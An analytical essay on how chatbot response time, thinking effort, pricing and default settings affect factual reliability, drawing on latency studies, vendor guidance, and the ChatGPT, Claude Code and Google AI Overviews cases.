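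Training can at least teach models to spend less time on easy problems. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of questions in a mathematics test and thought more often on harder competition problems. It was more accurate when it skipped thinking, but this is weak evidence that it chose well, because it would be more accurate on easy questions anyway. *Ada-RS* (2026) warns that poorly tuned rewards can make a model always think or never think. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) argues that models trained this way mostly learn their trainer's idea of which questions need thought. That idea could easily be wrong for factual questions, because a trainer cannot tell from a question whether the model has stored the answer.

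Changing the effort level during a conversation can cause delay. Providers cache the results of earlier prefill, and Anthropic warns that changing the effort level for the whole request can invalidate that cache. The model then has to process the conversation again. Some newer Claude models avoid this by accepting an effort level for a single message.

### Vendors' advice on factual lookups

Vendors mostly recommend little thinking for simple facts. Google advises minimal or low thinking for fact retrieval and gives the question about DeepMind as an example. OpenAI lists "fast information retrieval" as a use for no reasoning and search as a use for low effort. For GPT-5.5, it suggests trying low effort first and switching reasoning off only if necessary. Anthropic recommends low effort for simple or speed-sensitive tasks, but suggests starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and lowering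 it only if tests show that quality holds.

Evidence suggests that long thinking adds little to factual recall. Turning thinking off is riskier than shortening it, since GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled between minimal and low effort. For obscure facts without search, low effort is therefore a better starting point than no thinking.

Lower effort can also make a model skip the step that helps most. Anthropic notes that lower effort generally means fewer tool calls, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort in long agent prompts. In the invented case, skipping the search would raise the share of wrong answers a user gets from 7% towards 25%. A product that relies on search should explicitly require it and record how often the model searches.

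Low effort may also suit questions about a document that the user supplies. *Effort is a trade, not a dial*, a training module for office workers, describes an experiment by Yuan and Zhang on three sets of documents. One model's summaries became less faithful to their sources as its thinking setting rose. The usual quality scores stayed flat, so someone who read only the summaries would probably not have noticed the decline.

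### Making the wait easier

Streaming shows text as the model generates it, so the user can start reading before the answer is complete. Google's models can also stream summaries of their thinking, which helps the user follow the model's progress during a long wait. But streaming shows claims before any final check, so a user may act on a claim that the check would have removed.

A product can also show a quick answer, mark it as provisional and correct it when a search finishes, though some users will have left by then. In the invented case, if 60% of users stay for 20 seconds, the final error rate is 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 25% = 14.2%, about halfway between the 7% rate for search and the 25% rate for an instant answer. This works best if a notification can reach the users who have left and nobody can do anything irreversible with the first answer.

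Work that nobody is waiting for, such as checking a report overnight, can run in the background. Providers sell batch processing for this, with a stated limit of up to 24 hours. In Fronset's data, half of the batches came back within 5.5 minutes and three quarters within 15 minutes. But 5.6% of those that finished took more than an hour, so a batch is a poor choice for something due in 20 minutes.

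Some providers also sell faster responses. OpenAI's *model guidance* lists Fast and Ultrafast modes for GPT-6 Astra. These modes help more when a product spends a long time on model reasoning than when it spends most of its time searching.

### Checking the choice before release

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for the questions a product's users ask, so the developer should repeat the measurement on a sample of real traffic before release. Anthropic recommends comparing how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good its answers are, with and without the change. For factual questions, the developer should also count wrong answers and abstentions separately, and record how often the model searched.

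The sample needs to include questions that the fast setting gets wrong. Saxton ran a model 18 times on two small tasks at three effort levels, and every run got full marks. High effort took about a third longer than low effort on one task and about 50% longer on the other. A test like this can show how much time extra effort adds, but not whether it would help on harder questions.

Occasional slow responses can change which option is best. If one search in ten takes 120 seconds instead of 20, the average wait for search rises from 20 to 30 seconds. In the invented case, search is then best only if the penalty for each second of waiting is below about 0.063. Short thinking, which was never the best option when every search took 20 seconds, is now best when the penalty is between 0.063 and 0.074.

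The developer should also look at accuracy among the slowest answers. If most of them are wrong, having the model abstain after a time limit would reduce both errors and waiting. The developer needs to repeat the whole check whenever the model changes or the provider adjusts its routing or default settings.

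## How commercial pressure on response time affects reliability

Slow answers lead to some loss of use, which providers can measure within weeks. Factual errors are harder to measure because users often don't notice them. This gives providers a reason to favor speed over reliability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shortened their models' default thinking to reduce waiting, but neither company's account shows whether users received more factual errors as a result.

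### What waiting costs a provider

Search companies measured how delays affected users long before chatbots became popular. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, describes experiments in which Google slowed its results pages for some users. A 100-millisecond delay reduced searches per user by 0.2%, and a 400-millisecond delay reduced them by 0.59%. The reduction from the 400-millisecond delay grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, these users still searched 0.21% less than others. *The Cost of Latency*, a blog post, reports that revenue per user fell by 4.3% when Microsoft slowed Bing's pages by two seconds.

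Chatbot users often wait many seconds for an answer, and most tolerate it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analyzed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. The median answer took 20 seconds. Because long answers take longer, the researchers compared each answer's time with that of similar answers from the same model. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that the visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%.

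Slow answers might also differ from fast ones in other ways, such as how hard the question was. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues looked at days when a model was slow for other visitors, since congestion lengthens a visitor's wait for reasons unrelated to the question. The estimate was similar, though less precise.

Most of the loss came from the slowest answers. The next table compares conversations to the fastest tenth, adjusting for model, topic and answer length.

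| Conversations, by how slow they were for their length | Median wait in seconds | Change in the chance of a second question, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 | Less than 0.5 |
| Ninth tenth | 55 | −0.9 |
| Slowest tenth | 111 | −3.6 |

A provider that wants to keep users asking questions would gain more from cutting its longest waits than from shortening a typical answer by a few seconds. Slow answers had no clear effect on whether visitors came back within a week.

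Visitors to compar:IA know they are testing models, so they may be unusually patient. But Chen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a website that gave people free access in return for their transcripts. When congestion slowed a reply, the user was less likely to send another message.

The number of follow-up questions is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Some people ask again because the first answer was wrong, and others stop because it told them everything they needed. But users may also stop because they believe a false answer, and the provider cannot tell from its data which users those are.

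### Speed and perceived quality

Users can rate a chatbot's answers lower when they arrive faster. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose responses began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay as a sign of deliberation, though a long wait sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system's reliability. The delay did not change how they used the chatbot.

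The way an answer appears can affect whether people call it incorrect. To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer from the same model to the same question instead of generating a new one. Stored answers appeared almost at once, while visitors could watch new ones being written. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that received votes in both forms. Leaving out ties, the average text won 57% of its votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also 7 points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once.

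Visitors penalized answers that appeared all at once, but they did not reward longer waits. Among answers that visitors watched being written, slower ones won no more often than faster ones. Estimates of the effect of doubling the wait range from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

User ratings are a poor guide to factual reliability. A provider that uses them to set its response time may be measuring presentation instead of accuracy. It could also make answers seem more thoughtful by adding a pause during which the model does no extra work.

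### Subscriptions and billing by the token

A provider's pricing affects how much computation it wants to spend. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 600 questions. If a direct answer costs the provider 0.2 cents and a deliberated one costs 2 cents, the month's answers cost $1.20 without deliberation and $12 with it. Because the fee is fixed, deliberation reduces the provider's margin from $18.80 to $8. If the provider instead bills by the token at twice its cost, deliberation raises its margin from $1.20 to $12.

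Free use has the same cost problem, with no fee to cover it. Advertising could change this somewhat by letting the provider earn money from each additional exchange, but it doesn't bring in more revenue when an answer takes more computation. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 for US users of the free version of ChatGPT and of Go, its low-cost subscription.

When customers pay for computation, they have to trust the provider's account of how much was needed. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, study majority voting by a provider that charges for each sample. The provider promises to stop sampling once one answer is far enough ahead, and it shows the customer every sample. Qiu and colleagues prove that a dishonest provider can still add samples and arrange them so that every one appears necessary.

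They also consider an auditor who knows how likely the model is to give each answer and uses the most powerful statistical test. If the auditor is allowed at most a 10% chance of falsely accusing an honest provider, a dishonest one can still overcharge substantially. It can overcharge most when the model's top two answers are almost equally likely, which tends to happen on difficult questions. The extra samples come from the same model, so the main harm is a larger bill and possibly a longer wait.

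The result shows that a provider could do this, not that any company does. Qiu and colleagues also cite research on the opposite kind of cheating, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. Customers who pay a fixed fee needn't worry about padded bills, but it is just as hard for them to check which model they got and how long it spent reasoning.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

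If a chatbot gives a user a wrong date or drug dose, the user bears most of the harm. The provider suffers only if the user notices and complains, leaves or sues. Many users don't check. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) describes usually trusting Google's AI answers, despite covering AI as a reporter.

In the invented case used earlier to choose a time budget, the user loses 10 points for a wrong answer, 1 for an abstention, and 0.05 for each second of waiting. Suppose the provider counts the full loss from waiting and abstentions, because those visibly drive users away, but only a tenth of the loss from wrong answers.

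| Option | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Cost per question to the user | Cost as the provider counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant answer | 25 | 2.70 | 0.45 |
| Short thinking | 22 | 2.58 | 0.60 |
| Search | 7 | 1.78 | 1.15 |

Search is the best option for the user, but the provider would choose the instant answer whenever it counted less than about half of the harm. Even a careful and honest provider would make this choice if it set the response time by what it can measure.

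Several things can counteract the pressure to respond quickly. Business customers may test a product before buying it, journalists and researchers publish error rates, and a reputation for mistakes can cost a company money. These incentives are most effective where errors are easy to detect.

### ChatGPT's default settings

OpenAI has repeatedly changed how long ChatGPT thinks by default. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the 2025 launch of GPT-5 made ChatGPT a single system that switched between models automatically. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning on December 11, 2025. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

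OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to saving money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* connects it to people's expectation that faster means better. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither reason.

The effect of this change on factual reliability is unclear. Even brief thinking helped GPT-5 a great deal on obscure facts, so losing it could significantly reduce accuracy. But the old system would have helped only if it identified which questions needed thinking, and routers are poor at this. GPT-5.2 was also a new model, so comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the change would not isolate the effect of dropping the old system.

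On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Light and Standard thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking, explaining that "we observed users prefer faster responses". It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and did not restore it until February 4, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks. On February 3, OpenAI made another small cut to Standard, "based on testing".

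OpenAI says it adjusts default thinking times through ongoing experiments on the balance between quality and speed, but its note on these changes includes no results. A small cut in thinking time might have had no effect on factual answers, or even reduced errors.

A fast setting on a newer model can be more reliable than a slow setting on an older one, so keeping a fast default does not necessarily make answers less reliable over time. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced the default model in May with GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company described as more accurate. Some paying customers also still have automatic thinking. ChatGPT Business has a setting that lets the model think for longer when the user has selected Instant.

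### Claude Code's default effort

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar decision in unusual detail. Because Claude Code is a programming tool, the account is evidence about how companies choose defaults and how users respond to them, not about factual recall. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the tool in February 2026 with high effort as the default. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

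In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It avoided the occasional very long waits and helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic made it the default on March 4. Soon after, users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. On April 7 Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

Between those dates, Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible with startup notices and a selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. The default therefore largely determines how long a model thinks, even for programmers who can change it. Fortune (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's Boris Cherny, that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Claude's desktop version or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. If users of a general chatbot also tend to keep the default, few free ChatGPT users will turn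 thinking on.

Two other mistakes make the effect of lower effort hard to measure. On March 26 Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on April 16 it added an instruction to write less, which lowered one test score by 3%. These changes cannot explain complaints made soon after March 4, but they probably account for many later ones.

Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Programmers can often notice a problem because their code fails, but someone who receives a wrong date has no such signal. A similar loss of factual reliability could therefore go unreported for much longer.

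OpenAI observed that its users preferred speed, while Anthropic heard from its users that they preferred intelligence. The users' tasks may explain the difference. A programmer who loses an hour to a bad change has good reason to wait another minute, but someone asking a casual question may not. The companies may also have measured different things. OpenAI does not say how it observed the preference, but if it looked at usage, it would have seen the effect of waiting more easily than the effect of mistakes. Anthropic reversed its decision because of explicit complaints about quality.

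### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows with its search results. Search users are used to getting results almost at once, so these answers are a natural place to look for the effects of time pressure.

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for the *New York Times* with questions from SimpleQA. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, when it used Gemini 3. Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported what the answers said. In Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, the company gives these results for 1,609 answers by Gemini 3:

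| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Wrong | 9% |

An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared each answer only with the passages that Google linked to, and Webb acknowledges that the model may have used other parts of the pages or other sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared claims with the full text of the cited pages and found 89% consistent, whereas Oumi found support for only 67%. Consistency ranged from 77% for jobs and education to 95% for health, excluding climate, where many answers took weather figures from Google's own data. The study treats its 9.64% of missing or incorrect claims as an upper limit on how often the answers were actually unfaithful to their sources.

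Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and contains wrong reference answers. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, the smaller set with corrected answers. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two tests are within about 3% of each other. That answers the objection about wrong reference answers fairly well, but not the one about what people search for, since both sets consist of difficult questions.

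Google's objection matters most for estimates of the total number of errors. The figure Chandler (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* seems to come from applying the SimpleQA error rate to Google searches in general. The error rate on ordinary searches could be much lower, or it could be higher on subjects that SimpleQA does not cover.

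None of this shows that time pressure caused the errors, because Oumi did not vary how long the model thought or how many pages it read. The results suggest that a fast product can be fairly reliable if it has good sources. Without search, GPT-5 got only about 41% of a sample of SimpleQA questions right after brief thinking. The comparison is rough because the models and the exact questions differ, and because Zhao and colleagues encouraged models to abstain.

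Google also improved accuracy without making the answers easier to check. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, the share of correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, a difference of about eight questions that could be due to chance. The share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, a difference of about 22 questions. Users who follow the links to verify an answer may therefore have more trouble than before.

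### Voice assistants and faster paid tiers

Waiting is more awkward in a spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested virtual characters that responded after different delays. When delays were longer, people rated the characters as less competent and less engaging, and were less willing to interact with them again. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that in written tasks, a very short wait made responses seem less thoughtful. Developers of voice assistants therefore have a stronger reason to keep the assistant from thinking or searching before it starts to speak.

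OpenAI has tried to avoid choosing between speed and reliability. It announced that since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or more reasoning. In October, OpenAI gave the voice model more short phrases to tell the user it is searching. The assistant can respond quickly and still take time over the answer. OpenAI's notes on these changes include no error rates, so it is unclear how often the voice model calls on another model when it should.

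Customers can also pay for speed. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that includes Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra in its tools for office work and programming. OpenAI also charges a premium for slower answers from o3-pro, which it recommended in 2025 for questions "where reliability matters more than speed" and a wait of a few minutes was acceptable. It supported this recommendation with a test in which a model passed a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass only about 66% of questions. These products show that some customers highly value speed and others reliability, so a single default will suit neither group well.

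### Published scores and default settings

Users learn little about a product from a factuality score measured at a setting they don't use. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 came in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each, which makes at least 15 combinations. Claude Fable 5.1 achieved its 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience at max effort, the highest setting available.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's settings depend on the user's plan. The table shows the options in late October 2026, when OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-6 to some paying users.

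| Plan | Model for instant answers | Longer thinking that the user can select |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Think, with the same model |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Medium and High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | Medium, High and Extra High, or Pro with GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's release notes name GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model. In either case, free users do not get GPT-6 Astra, so its factuality scores at high effort are for a different model and setting from theirs. ChatGPT switches even subscribers to the $200 plan from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort when they reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro.

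The default is not always less reliable than the published score. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers at high effort than at low effort, so a test at high effort would have made its error rate look worse. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 Instant with a small amount of reasoning for harder questions, so even an instant model may do some thinking. ChatGPT can also search the web, unlike a model taking a closed-book test.

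Users therefore cannot predict whether a model will be more or less reliable at its default setting than at the published one. Providers could remove this uncertainty by testing each default setting with the tools users normally have and publishing the accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions. They would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the thinking time.

### When pressure for speed helps

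If a short answer is right as often as a long one, the longer wait only wastes the user's time. Longer thinking often adds wrong answers on closed-book questions, so a company that shortens it to please impatient users may unintentionally improve factual reliability. Pressure for speed is more dangerous when it leads a company to remove thinking altogether or make the model skip a search.

Companies can also reduce waiting without reducing the work behind an answer. They can run several parts of a task at the same time, as OpenAI began to do in GPT-6 Pro in October 2026. Faster hardware produces the same number of tokens in less time. Since October, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or searching, then add what it finds.

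Cheaper computation would weaken some of the financial reasons for limiting how much a model thinks for free users. If tokens cost a tenth as much, a provider could generate ten times as many for the same money, but generating them one after another would still take ten times as long unless the model also became faster. Lower costs therefore help parallel methods, such as voting and checking several claims at once, more than they help long deliberation. The provider may instead spend the savings on serving more people or running a larger model.

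### Separating speed from cost

Less deliberation makes an answer faster and cheaper, so when a company shortens deliberation, it is rarely clear which benefit the company wanted. In January 2026, OpenAI gave users' preference for speed as its reason. In March, Anthropic gave long waits as its main reason and mentioned a further benefit for usage limits. These statements are good evidence that waiting influenced the decisions, but not that it was the only influence.

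Companies' restrictions on thinking suggest that cost matters too. OpenAI reserves most thinking levels for paying customers and limits how much those customers can use them. If it cared only about users' impatience, it could let free users choose any level they were willing to wait for. Saving money is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for the December 2025 change, though the restrictions do not prove it.

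A provider could run an experiment to separate the effects of a shorter wait on users from those of less deliberation. One group would get the normal service. A second would get the same amount of deliberation on faster hardware, so that only the wait changes. A third would get less deliberation, with a pause added to keep the wait the same. The provider would then check a random sample of factual answers from each group and count errors, abstentions and follow-up questions.

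Checking the facts would take the most work, because a person or a model with search has to check each answer, whereas the provider records follow-up questions automatically. If 10% of answers are normally wrong, detecting a rise to 11% takes about 15,000 checked answers in each group, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm.
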